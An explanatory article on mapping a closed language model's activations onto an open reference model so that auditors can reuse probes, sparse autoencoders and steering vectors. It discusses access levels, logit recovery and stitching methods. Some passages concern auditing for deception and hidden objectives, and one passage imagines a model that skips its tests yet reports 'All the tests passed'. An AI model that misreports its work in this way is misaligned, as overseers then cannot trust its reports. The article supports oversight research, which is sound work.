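# Can outside auditors map an AI model's internals without paired access?

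## Why interpretability tools do not carry over from one model to another

Interpretability is the study of what a trained AI model computes between input and output. Researchers have built tools that detect a concept inside a model, list the concepts active at a given moment, or change the model's behaviour from within. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually build each tool for one model and start again for the next.

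This is a problem for outside auditors, who examine models they did not build. Good tools exist for several open models, whose weights anyone can download. The model under audit (the *target model*) is often closed, and its developer may show the auditor only part of its internals. The auditor could try to use tools built for an open model that they control fully (the *reference model*), but first has to work out how the two models' internals correspond.

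### Layers and activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 16 in a small model and 80 in some large ones. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately.

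*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers communicate. Each layer takes its input from the vector and adds its result back to it, so the vector at any depth is the original token's vector plus everything earlier layers have added. This running sum is the residual stream. Its value at one token after one layer is an *activation*, or hidden state. An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and the activations for many inputs form a cloud of points in that space. Researchers often use the activation at the last token, the only position with access to the whole prompt.

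### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

A *probe* scores an activation for one concept. The simplest probe is a direction, a vector w with as many entries as the activation h. The score is w·h, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Armstrong and colleagues built a sentiment probe by averaging a model's activations on 50 positive reviews and subtracting their average on 50 negative ones. A review counts as positive if it scores above the midpoint between the two averages. Across eleven models, each with its own probe, this method classified an average of 89.5% of reviews correctly.

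A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) takes in an activation and gives out a much longer list, nearly all zeros, whose few non-zero entries are the active "features". It has two halves, which Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, write as follows:

- encoder: f = σ(xW_e + b_e), where x is the activation and σ sets weak entries to zero
- decoder: x ≈ fW_d + b_d, which rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction for each active feature

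Training pushes the SAE to rebuild activations accurately with few features. People or other models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it. In one of Google's public SAEs for its Gemma 2 model, feature 13419 is labeled "Chess-related terminology and figures", so a page of chess commentary should activate it.

A researcher can also change a model's behaviour by adding a direction, called a *steering vector*, to its activations while it runs. Armstrong and colleagues took the difference between average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. When they added this "refusal direction" to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the model refused 99% of harmless prompts. The same vector can be used for both probing and steering, but Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found in three models that the direction that best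 detects truthfulness or sentiment is not the one that best steers towards it.

All of these tools depend on the position of each number in the activation. A probe, for example, multiplies its 17th number by the activation's 17th number, and the result is meaningful only if the activation's 17th number plays the same role as it did when the researcher built the probe.

### What differs between two models

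The easiest difference to see between models is width, the number of values in each activation. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, lists widths of 2,048, 4,096 and 5,120. A probe with 2,048 entries cannot score an activation with 4,096, so that mismatch is obvious. But Qwen3-1.7B and the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B both have a width of 2,048, so a probe from one will run on the other and return a score without any error message.

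A measurement taken on one model with a tool built for another will probably be meaningless, because the two models need not use the same axes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observed that one can rotate the whole residual stream without changing a model's behaviour. If one multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation, and every matrix that reads from it by the reverse rotation, the two rotations cancel. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that the rotated model gives the same output as the original for every input. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested this on a model with 200 million parameters, after adjusting its normalisation step to treat all axes alike. The rotation hardly changed the model's prediction error, and retraining from a different random start changed it more.

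Training therefore has no basis for settling on one orientation, because it corrects a model according to its outputs, which are the same in every orientation. However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also found that real models do not treat all directions alike. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. The researchers suspect that the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, causes this because it adjusts each coordinate separately. But a general preference for axes does not determine which axis carries which concept.

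The scale of activations also differs between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured the per-dimension variance of activations among texts of the same class. It was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, which makes the standard deviation some 600 to 800 times larger in Gemma. A threshold or steering strength chosen for one model would be useless in the other.

Finally, the same content may appear at different depths in different models. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 pairs of models and reconstructed each layer of one model best from a band of neighbouring layers in the other, with no neat one-to-one match between layers.

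### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation consists of only two numbers. In the reference model, the first number tracks how favourable a review is and the second how formal it is. The target model has learned the same thing, except that every point is rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, so (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The reference model's sentiment probe is the direction (1, 0), which picks out the first number, and a positive score means praise.

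| Review | Activation in the reference | Probe score | Activation in the target | Same probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal praise | (3, 1) | 3 | (−1, 3) | −1 (wrong) |
| Casual praise | (2, −2) | 2 | (2, 2) | 2 |
| Formal complaint | (−2, 2) | −2 | (−2, −2) | −2 |
| Casual complaint | (−3, −1) | −3 | (1, −3) | 1 (wrong) |

The probe is perfect in the reference model but no better than chance in the target, where it detects casual language. An SAE feature that fires when the first number is positive would fail in the same way, because it would still be labelled "praise" but would fire on the target's two casual reviews. Adding the steering vector (2, 0) makes the reference model more favourable but makes the target model less formal. The probe (0, 1) classifies all four of the target's reviews correctly, so the target still encodes whether a review is favourable.

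In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) found much the same thing in real but small models. Pythia-70m, an open language model, has nine versions with the same design but different random starts. McCann trained an SAE on one version and applied it to the others. From the third of the six layers onward, its reconstructions of their activations were less accurate than guessing the average activation every time. After McCann fitted a single rotation for each pair of versions, the same SAE recovered 85% to 99% of the variation. The rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations.

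Steering vectors also failed to carry over. Applied unchanged to another version, they shifted its predictions 1.8 to 10 times as far as they shifted those of the version they came from. These ratios measure the size of the shift, not whether it went in the intended direction. McCann did not test large models, and models from different developers may well differ by more than a rotation.

Closely related models are an exception, because some probes do carry over between them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports on probes for harmful requests in four model families. Probes trained on a base model separated harmful from harmless requests about as well in a chat model and a reasoning model derived from it, although the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. Directions 35 degrees apart are still largely aligned (their cosine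 is 0.82). If the target is a modified version of an open model, the auditor may be able to use some probes trained on the open model without changing them.

### The alignment map

For unrelated models, the auditor needs an *alignment map*. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the function that sends each input's representation in one model to the same input's representation in the other. In the example above, the map from the target to the reference sends (x, y) to (y, −x). It sends the target's activation for the formal praise, (−1, 3), back to (3, 1), and the old probe gives the right answer again.

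How hard the map is to find depends mainly on whether the auditor has *paired data*, meaning activations from both models on the same inputs, matched by input. With pairs, the task is ordinary regression. If tᵢ is the target's activation on input i and rᵢ is the reference's, the auditor looks for the matrix M and offset b that minimize the sum of ‖Mtᵢ + b − rᵢ‖². In the example, which needs no offset, any two of the reviews determine M unless their activations lie exactly opposite each other. In 4,096 dimensions, it takes 4,096 independent pairs to fix every entry of M, or fewer if the auditor assumes something about the map, such as that it is a rotation.

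With *unpaired data*, the auditor has a cloud of activations from each model but doesn't know which points match. The coordinates of a single point don't help. Syrota and colleagues explain that the auditor can use only the distances between points within each cloud and how densely the points are packed in different regions. The auditor has to find a matching under which the two clouds have the same shape.

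Sometimes more than one matching fits the distances. The four reviews in the table form a parallelogram, which looks the same after half a turn. A matching that swaps formal praise with casual complaint and casual praise with formal complaint therefore reproduces all six distances between the reviews, just as the correct matching does. The probe gets every review wrong under the swapped matching, but the auditor can't rule it out from the distances alone. If the casual complaint were slightly further out, at (−4, −1) in the reference and (1, −4) in the target, all six distances would differ from one another and only the correct matching would fit.

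Syrota and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, exact symmetries of this kind are rare, and that an arbitrarily small change in the data distribution can remove them. The method also needs a distance measure that gives the same results in both models. Straight-line distance works if one cloud is a rotated copy of the other, but not if the space is stretched or bent in one model relative to the other.

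An auditor who can send prompts to the target model and read its activations can create pairs by running the same prompts through the reference model. The unpaired problem arises when the auditor has activations but not the texts that produced them, as might happen if a developer released a sample of stored activations but withheld its users' prompts.

### What the auditor is asking

The question is whether an auditor with a given kind of access to a given target model can build a good enough alignment map between it and the reference model. The map is good enough for a given tool if it lets the reference model's version work about as well in the target as one built there from scratch.

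Whether outside auditors can map a model's internals without paired access may depend on the tool they want to use. Probes and SAEs only require reading activations, while steering requires changing them as the target model runs. The answer may also depend on how closely the target is related to the reference model, and on the auditors' access, which can range from outputs alone to the full weights. The approach assumes that separately trained models come to represent the world in similar ways, since otherwise no good map exists.

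An auditor who can read the target's activations may be able to build tools from scratch instead of reusing those made for a reference model. Armstrong and colleagues note that the auditor can rebuild a refusal direction in the target from the same prompts that defined it in the reference. But training and labelling an SAE for a new model typically means processing billions of tokens, according to Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) in *Atlas-Alignment*. They fitted maps between models on 500,000 text sequences, and estimate that reusing a labelled SAE reduces the resources needed to interpret a new model by a factor of ten to a hundred.

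Auditors can easily confuse two aims, the first of which is to find where a known concept sits in the target. Puri and colleagues mapped the chess feature from Gemma 2 into three Llama models and found components there that responded to chess commentary. They also searched for a group of features about secrets and deception. Such a search can only find what the auditor thought to look for, and a single label may cover several different things. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that one all-purpose deception probe improved only slightly on earlier probes, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception could have brought more than three times the gain. If a deception probe detects nothing in the target, that is weak evidence about kinds of deception it was not built to detect.

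The other aim is to discover something in the target that the reference model lacks, such as a hidden objective that only the target's training put there. Borrowed tools are much worse suited to this, since the reference has no feature, and so no label, for a concept it never learned. There is also a geometric limit if the reference model is narrower than the target. Chen and colleagues show that an SAE carried from a smaller model to a larger one can detect features only within a subspace no wider than the smaller model. When they carried SAEs from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the 9-billion one, the SAEs failed to explain 21% to 42% of the variation in the larger model's activations. That remainder might contain something new to the target, but it would also contain every error in the map, and an auditor cannot distinguish the two from the size of the remainder.

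## What the auditor's access yields

To align two models, an auditor needs vectors from the target. The auditor's access determines how many vectors they can get and which part of the model the vectors come from. People usually describe this access as black-, grey- or white-box. Black-box access gives the auditor only the target's outputs, grey-box access adds some signals from inside the model, and white-box access includes its weights and activations.

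Papers define grey-box access, the middle category, differently. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) counts the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses the term for the access of a company that deploys someone else's model and holds its logs, prompts and tool records, but nothing from inside the model. An auditor with grey-box access may therefore have thousands of numbers per token or none. It is more useful to ask which vectors the auditor receives, and whether they can get the reference model's vector for the same input.

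| What the auditor receives | Vectors from the target | Can the auditor pair them with the reference's? |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | None | There is nothing to pair |
| Probabilities of a few tokens | A small part of the output scores | Yes, but only for the end of the network |
| Full logits (scores for every token) | The final hidden state, up to an unknown linear map | Yes, but only for the end of the network |
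| A separate embedding endpoint | Usually none, as the vectors come from another model | Yes, but with the wrong model |
| Activations for inputs the auditor chooses | Activations at every layer the developer opens | Yes |
| Activations without their inputs | Activations at every layer the developer stored | No |

### Text only

An auditor who sees only text has no activations from the target model to align. They could run an open model over the target's transcripts and apply the open model's SAE or probes, but the results would describe the open model's representations of the text.

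Suppose two target models each output "All the tests passed." One ran the tests, and the other skipped them and represents the claim internally as false. If the rest of the two transcripts is the same, the open model computes the same activations for both, because its activations depend only on its weights and the text in front of it. No probe on those activations can tell the honest model from the dishonest one. The method can still sort transcripts, for example by finding the few in 100,000 that discuss deception, but it does so as a text classifier and gives no information about the target that the text doesn't already contain.

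A more ambitious plan is to train an open model, called a surrogate, to imitate the target and then study the surrogate. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that investigators with black-box access often have to rely on surrogates, and that their conclusions deserve less confidence as a result. They list measuring the uncertainty of such findings as an open problem. Training only makes the surrogate's outputs resemble the target's, and as the rotation argument showed, two models can give identical outputs for every input and still have different activations. In practice, the outputs won't match that closely. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, distinguish copies that perform as well as the original on some set of tasks from copies that give the same output on every input. An auditor can compare the two models only on the prompts they try,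 and a hidden objective might affect the target's behaviour only on other prompts.

If the target is a lightly modified version of the open model, the two models' activations may be close. But the auditor has no activations from the target to check this against.

### How logits relate to activations

A language model's last step turns an activation into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary:

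z = Wh

Here h is the final hidden state (after the model's last normalisation step), z is the list of logits, and W is a matrix with one row per token and one column per entry of h. In one family of Llama models, according to Carlini and colleagues, h has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, depending on the model, and z has 32,000. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, giving token i a probability of e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all tokens j.

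W has far more rows than columns. If its columns are linearly independent (*full column rank*), different hidden states always produce different logits, so the logits z determine the hidden state h. Someone who knows W can then compute h = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀz.

The auditor of a closed model doesn't know W. For any invertible matrix G, Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h), so the same logits could come from the matrix WG and the hidden state G⁻¹h. The auditor can therefore recover h only up to an unknown linear map.

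In the earlier example of four reviews, the target's activations were (−1, 3) for formal praise, (2, 2) for casual praise, (−2, −2) for the formal complaint and (1, −3) for the casual one. Suppose these are final hidden states, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The logits for formal praise are then −1, 3 and 2. For every review, the third logit is the sum of the first two, so the logit vectors all lie in a plane, and any two logits determine the third.

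An auditor who doesn't know W might use the first and third logits as coordinates, which puts the reviews at (−1, 2), (2, 4), (−2, −4) and (1, −2). The auditor also has the reference model's activations for the same four reviews, so they can fit a map by regression. This map recovers the sentiment probe's scores in the reference model exactly, since the third logit minus the first gives 3, 2, −2 and −3. The method works in general. If r = Mh + b maps the true hidden state h to the reference activations r, then r = (MG)(G⁻¹h) + b, so regression on the auditor's coordinates, G⁻¹h, finds MG instead of M.

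Without pairs, the unknown G is a much bigger problem. In the reference, formal praise is 6.3 units from the casual complaint, and casual praise is 5.7 from the formal complaint. In the auditor's new coordinates, those distances are 4.5 and 8.9, which reverses their order. A method that matches the two clouds by straight-line distances would be using the wrong distances.

Interfaces that reveal scores usually give log probabilities, not logits. This loses little information, because a log probability is the logit minus a number that is the same for every token. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proves that a model's probabilities, like its logits, occupy a space with no more dimensions than h has entries. The assumption of full column rank also holds well. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models. In five of them, the number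 of dimensions the logits spanned almost exactly matched the model's width. The exception was the small version of GPT-2, whose logits spanned about 757 dimensions instead of 768.

The bigger limitation is that logits come from the end of the network. The residual stream is a running sum, so many sets of layer contributions can add up to the same final state. Fedzechkina and colleagues cite earlier work that found the true answer in the hidden states of some layers even when the model gave a false one. An auditor looking for such a discrepancy needs the earlier layers. Layers tend to match others at a similar depth, so a map from the target's final state would probably work best with tools built on the reference's last few layers.

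### What a few probabilities reveal

Full logits are rare outside open models, so it matters how much information the top few contain. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested this on three open models that accept images. They showed each model a picture and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained some object. They then trained linear probes to recover other facts about the picture, using either the model's hidden states or its logits for that one word.

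In photographs, one such fact was whether a person was present when the question was about something else. For the model Qwen3-VL-8B, probes on hidden states got this right 94% of the time and probes on several hundred logits 92%, where guessing would score 50%. With only the 20 largest logits for each answer, the score fell to 58%. The other two models scored 58% and 62% with 20 logits. In computer-drawn scenes, probes estimated how many other objects were present. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average error was 0.6 objects with hidden states, 0.84 with several hundred logits, and 1.55 with only 20, compared with 2 for always guessing the same number.

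A lot of information the model wasn't asked for survives to the last layer, but most of it is spread across logits that a top-20 list omits. The experiment covers only one word of output. A long answer gives a new list at each token, which should help somewhat.

The researchers also trained their probes on labelled examples from each model's own logits. Performance levelled off at around 5,000 queries, although 100 were enough to beat chance. An auditor can do the same with a closed model, without a reference model. The auditor can also compare logits across models without an alignment map if the vocabularies overlap, because each logit belongs to a named token, such as "yes", that can be matched between models.

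### What commercial interfaces return

In 2024, two groups showed that commercial interfaces revealed more than their developers had realised. Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial model whose interface returned full logits, but both groups found ways to reconstruct them from partial outputs. Carlini and colleagues recovered the final matrix W of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a linear map, along with the models' widths, 1,024 and 2,048. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the width of gpt-3.5-turbo was about 4,096. Neither group recovered any earlier layer.

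After Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google, both companies changed their interfaces to make this harder. Finlayson and colleagues had argued for keeping such access, partly because it lets outsiders detect unannounced changes to a model. That would help an auditor with an alignment map, since a map fitted before a change may no longer suit the model.

Interfaces have since become more restrictive. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* lists a maximum of 20 tokens with log probabilities at each position, and support varies by model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error message saying that reasoning models don't support log probabilities. (Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer.) The users did get some log probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, at least with reasoning switched off. That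 may not be possible with GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max" but no "none". Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, also lists log probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models.

Google introduced log probabilities for Gemini and dropped them from newer models about a year later. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. The next year a developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum why the newer models no longer returned them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that the change was intended for all 3.X models. Fedzechkina and colleagues list Gemini among the models that reveal 20 logits, but that is now true only of older versions. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page says that requests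 for log probabilities are ignored when Claude is called through software written for OpenAI's models.

An ordinary customer auditing one of the newest closed models will therefore often get text and nothing else.

### A separate embedding endpoint

Many developers also sell an *embedding endpoint*, a service that takes a text and returns a single vector representing its meaning. Customers use these vectors mainly for search, because texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. An auditor might hope to use the endpoint to map the model's internals, since it accepts any text and returns the kind of vector that alignment requires.

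But the vector usually comes from a different model than the chat model. A chat model learns to predict the next token, while an embedding model learns to place similar texts close together, which a small network can do with little compute. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists six embedding models with 109 to 278 million parameters, whereas chat models typically have billions. The six models return vectors of 512 or 768 numbers, and most are built on older text encoders such as BERT.

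An auditor who aligned such an endpoint with the reference model could get an excellent map that might pass every check on held-out texts. But the map would be to the embedding model, so a deception probe applied through it would show how the embedding model represents the text. The six models are public, and a developer could instead build its endpoint from its chat model, so the auditor should ask which model the endpoint uses. As a partial test, the auditor can check whether the endpoint still returns identical vectors after the developer replaces the chat model. If it does, the vectors don't come from the new chat model.

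### Activations for inputs the auditor chooses

If the developer lets the auditor submit text and read the resulting activations, the auditor only has to run the same text through the reference model to get paired data. Methods for unpaired data are then unnecessary, because the auditor knows which vectors belong together.

Researchers who align open models already work this way. Sudakov and colleagues ran the same prompts through both models and recorded the activation at the last token in every layer. They had only 1,030 training conversations and set some of those aside for choosing settings.

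Several things could weaken the argument in a real audit:

- **Different tokens.** Two models may cut the same text into different tokens, so the tenth token in one need not match the tenth in the other. Comparing only the last token avoids this.
- **Hidden instructions.** A developer may add its own instructions before the auditor's text. The target then processes a longer input than the reference does, which makes the pairs less accurate. The auditor needs either those instructions or an interface without them.
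- **Query limits.** A developer might allow only 200 prompts. That is too few to fix every entry of a large map, but the auditor still knows which activations match. They can fit a simpler map, or use the prompts as anchors.
- **Altered activations.** To protect its model, a developer might rotate the activations before releasing them. If it always applies the same rotation, regression absorbs it, just as it absorbed G above. A new random rotation for each query would make the pairs useless, but it would also destroy the distances that unpaired methods rely on.
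- **Inputs the reference can't process.** GPT-6 Astra accepts images and has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens. If the reference model can't take such inputs, the auditor has to fit the map on shorter texts and assume that it also holds for long sessions.

These problems make the pairs fewer or less accurate, and the last one leaves some inputs without pairs. The auditor still wouldn't do better by ignoring the pairs they have in any of these cases. The argument therefore holds up well, provided the auditor can read activations.

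Few outside auditors can map a model's internals. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) summarise the access that different auditors typically have. A company's own teams have white-box access, trusted third parties have grey-box access, and outside researchers have black-box access. Their examples of grey-box tasks include reviewing documentation and running safety tests under controlled conditions, neither of which requires activations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. They want auditors to have secure access to non-public information, including model internals. Until that happens, most auditors will lack activations. If they could get activations for their own prompts, they would also have paired data,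 because they could match each prompt to its activations.

### Activations without their inputs

That leaves stored activations whose texts the developer has withheld or deleted, for instance to protect its users. Such records are probably uncommon. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that activations exist only briefly while a model runs and that developers rarely save them. A developer that chose to collect them could also collect activations on public texts, which would give the auditor pairs.

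Even without the texts, the auditor may not need an unpaired method. If they can submit their own prompts to the same model and read the same layer, they can fit a map on those prompts and apply it to the stored activations. The map depends on the two models and the layers, so the auditor doesn't need to know which text produced each stored vector. The map may be less accurate if the stored conversations differ a lot from the auditor's prompts.

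In the remaining, narrow case, the auditor has stored activations but cannot run the model that produced them. The developer may have retired the model or may refuse to run outsiders' prompts. Jha and colleagues study a similar situation, in which someone has a database of embeddings from an unknown model that they cannot query. The researchers' method, vec2vec, translates the embeddings into a known model's space without any paired embeddings, which let them infer facts about the original texts.

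That result complicates the privacy argument for deleting the texts. An auditor who can align the stored activations well enough to apply interpretability tools can probably also learn something about what users wrote. A developer can better protect its users by giving the auditor activations for texts that contain no private information, such as the auditor's own prompts.

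## Aligning two models on the same inputs: stitching layers

Researchers call an alignment map fitted on paired data a *stitching layer*, or stitch, because they first used such maps to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. They trained a small map between the two parts and checked whether the hybrid still worked.

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to compare image-recognition networks (recounted in Balogh and Jelasity, 2024, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*). In 2021, Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak found that networks trained on the same task in different ways lost little accuracy when stitched together. They took this as a sign that successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

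An auditor has no use for the hybrid itself, only for the map, which has to run from the target to the reference.

### Matching texts and tokens

The texts need no labels, and the number required varies a lot. Chen and colleagues used 180,000 passages of web text, while Sudakov and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts.

How well a map works also depends on the texts used to fit it. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted maps between pairs of embedding models on Wikipedia articles and film reviews, then used a classifier built for the receiving model to sort other texts by topic. On news stories, the classifier's accuracy was 71% to 86% on mapped vectors and 92% to 93% on the receiving model's own. On a set of encyclopedia entries, accuracy fell from 99% on the receiving model's own vectors to between 54% and 80% on mapped ones. It recovered to between 94% and 97% when they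 added 128 of those entries to the fitting texts. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the map is largely independent of the task, but the gaps are large enough that an auditor should fit the map on texts that include some like those they plan to examine. For a chat model, that means whole conversations with their formatting. Chen and colleagues left out the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, and suspect that this is why their maps did worse on chat prompts.

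The auditor also has to pair up tokens when the two models cut a text differently. One model might store "1989" as a single token and another as "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, give a procedure for this:

1. Compare the next token of each model. If both spell the same text, pair their activations and move on.
2. If not, extend whichever side has the shorter text by one token, and repeat until the two sides spell the same text.
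3. Pair the activations at the last token on each side.

In the example, this pairs "1989" in one model with "9" in the other, so both models have processed the whole year. The procedure worked on 992 of 1,000 texts for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Most failures were chats with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks or emoji. *SharedSAE* (2026) extends the procedure to five models but limits how far each side can grow, so it can't align very long runs of digits.

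Gorbett and Jana use a simpler rule that pairs each token with the other model's first token ending at the same character or later. This would pair "198" with "1989", even though the second model has processed an extra digit. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) instead pools each model's activations over shared stretches of text. Using only the last token of each prompt avoids this mismatch, but yields only one pair per prompt at each layer.

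### Choosing the layers

The simplest rule is to match layers by relative depth, so that layer 8 of 16 goes with layer 16 of 32. Chen and colleagues instead fixed a layer in the smaller model and searched the larger one for the layer whose activations correlated best with that layer's. They measured correlation with SVCCA, which reduces each layer's activations to their main directions and then finds the combinations of those directions that correlate most strongly between the two layers. For Gemma 2, this method matched layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model with layer 33 of the 9-billion-parameter one.

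Such measures can be unreliable for transformers. Balogh and Jelasity trained ten small image transformers that differed only in their random starting points, then checked whether each layer's best match in another network was the layer at the same position. Under linear CKA, a popular similarity measure, this was true only 35% of the time, compared with 96% in ResNets, an older type of image network. Some of these errors may matter little, since neighbouring layers often have similar activations.

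Layers may not correspond one to one. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, compared Llama and Qwen models while letting each layer match several others. A single layer in the shallower model often matched several consecutive layers in the deeper one. When they used these matches to reconstruct activations on new texts, the correlation with the true activations was between 0.38 and 0.56, slightly higher than the 0.35 to 0.52 they got with only the single best layer.

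### Three ways to fit the map

Let each row of a matrix T be the target's activation on one input, and the same row of R the reference's activation on that input. Subtract the average activation from each matrix first. The three usual fits are:

- **Orthogonal Procrustes:** minimize ‖TQ − R‖² over matrices Q with QᵀQ = I. The solution is Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of TᵀR.
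- **Affine stitch:** minimize ‖TM − R‖² over all matrices M. The solution is M = (TᵀT)⁻¹TᵀR, if there are enough independent pairs for the inverse to exist. Adding back the averages gives the offset b = r̄ − t̄M, where t̄ and r̄ are the average activations.
- **Ridge regression:** minimize ‖TM − R‖² + λ‖M‖². The solution is M = (TᵀT + λI)⁻¹TᵀR, where λ is a positive number that the auditor chooses.

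Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths. Expanding ‖TQ − R‖² therefore gives ‖T‖² + ‖R‖² − 2 trace(QᵀTᵀR), and only the last term depends on Q. The singular value decomposition splits TᵀR into a rotation or reflection U, a stretch Σ and another rotation or reflection Vᵀ. The trace is largest when Q = UVᵀ, which leaves out the stretch.

For the four reviews in the earlier example, TᵀR has rows (2, −10) and (26, −2). Procrustes then gives the Q with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is the correct map from (x, y) to (y, −x).

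Procrustes assumes that the two clouds of activations have the same shape and size. It can't correct a difference in scale like the one between Llama and Gemma, so the auditor has to rescale the activations first. If the models have different widths, the auditor also has to pad the narrower activations with zeros or compress the wider ones.

An affine stitch can stretch some directions and shrink others, and it works between models of different widths. It assumes only that the relationship between the two models' activations is linear apart from an offset. But it has more parameters to fit than a rotation does: 16.8 million compared with 8.4 million for two models of width 4,096.

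Ridge regression also assumes that the entries of M are small unless the data show otherwise. This gives a unique answer even with fewer pairs than dimensions, but the answer may be poor. Suppose the auditor has only the formal praise, (−1, 3) in the target and (3, 1) in the reference, and skips the centring. With a tiny λ, ridge regression sends the casual praise to about (1.2, 0.4) instead of the correct (2, −2), because it shrinks any part of M towards zero if the pairs don't determine it. Procrustes would narrow the options to the correct rotation and one mirror image of it.

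Lähner and Moeller, in *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces* (2023), compared fits of this kind on small networks that compress and rebuild images of handwritten digits. They passed one network's 50-number summary of each image through a map, then had another network rebuild the image from the result. The table gives the error on new images. A single network doing both steps had an error of 0.476.

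| Type of map | Fitted on the full training set | Fitted on 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift | 0.536 | 0.551 |
| Linear map | 0.485 | 0.500 |
| Small neural network | 0.486 to 0.491 | 0.673 to 0.768 |

The linear map did best in both cases. The neural network can represent any linear map closely, but with 100 pairs it fitted the training images and failed on new ones. These networks are tiny compared with language models, but the result suggests that an auditor should start with a linear map and use a more flexible one only if it does better on texts not used for fitting.

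### Fitting activations or fitting answers

All three fits above are examples of *direct matching*, in which the stitch tries to reproduce the receiving model's activations. Much of the older research used *task-loss matching* instead. There, researchers freeze both half-networks and train the stitch until the hybrid gives the right answers on some task, such as naming the object in a picture. In symbols, let f(x) and g(x) be the two models' activations on input x, let h be the receiving model's remaining layers, and let y be the correct answer:

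- direct matching: choose the stitch S that brings S(f(x)) as close as possible to g(x)
- task-loss matching: choose the stitch S that brings h(S(f(x))) as close as possible to y

Task-loss matching never uses g(x), so it accepts any activation that leads to the right answer, even one the receiving model would never produce by itself.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, saw signs of this in small image networks. Stitches from a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another could reach high accuracy, although layers that far apart should compute different things. They suspected that the stitches weren't producing the representations that the receiving layers normally receive.

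Balogh and Jelasity then tested both kinds of fit by comparing each network's layers with one another. Under any sensible measure, a layer should be most similar to itself. Direct matching met this standard for every layer, while task-loss matching met it for 64% of layers in ResNets and 24% in image transformers. They had started every task-trained stitch from a direct-matching solution, so the training itself caused the failures. They attribute the failures to activations that were outside the receiving layer's normal range but still produced correct answers.

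In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They then trained a stitch between them on colour patches alone, with each colour assigned to a digit. The hybrid classified the patches with 100% accuracy, although they contained no shapes. The digit network's accuracy on its own task was 99%. They also replaced the sending network with random noise grouped into clusters, one for each class. Accuracy was 100% when they fed the noise into the later layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but under 5% when they fed it into the earliest layers.

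Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the sending representations form tidy clusters. The geometry supports this, because in a space with at least nine dimensions, an affine map can send ten cluster centres in general position to any ten points. The stitch can therefore send each cluster to where the receiving network gives the desired answer, whatever the clusters represent. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues added noise to make the clusters overlap more.

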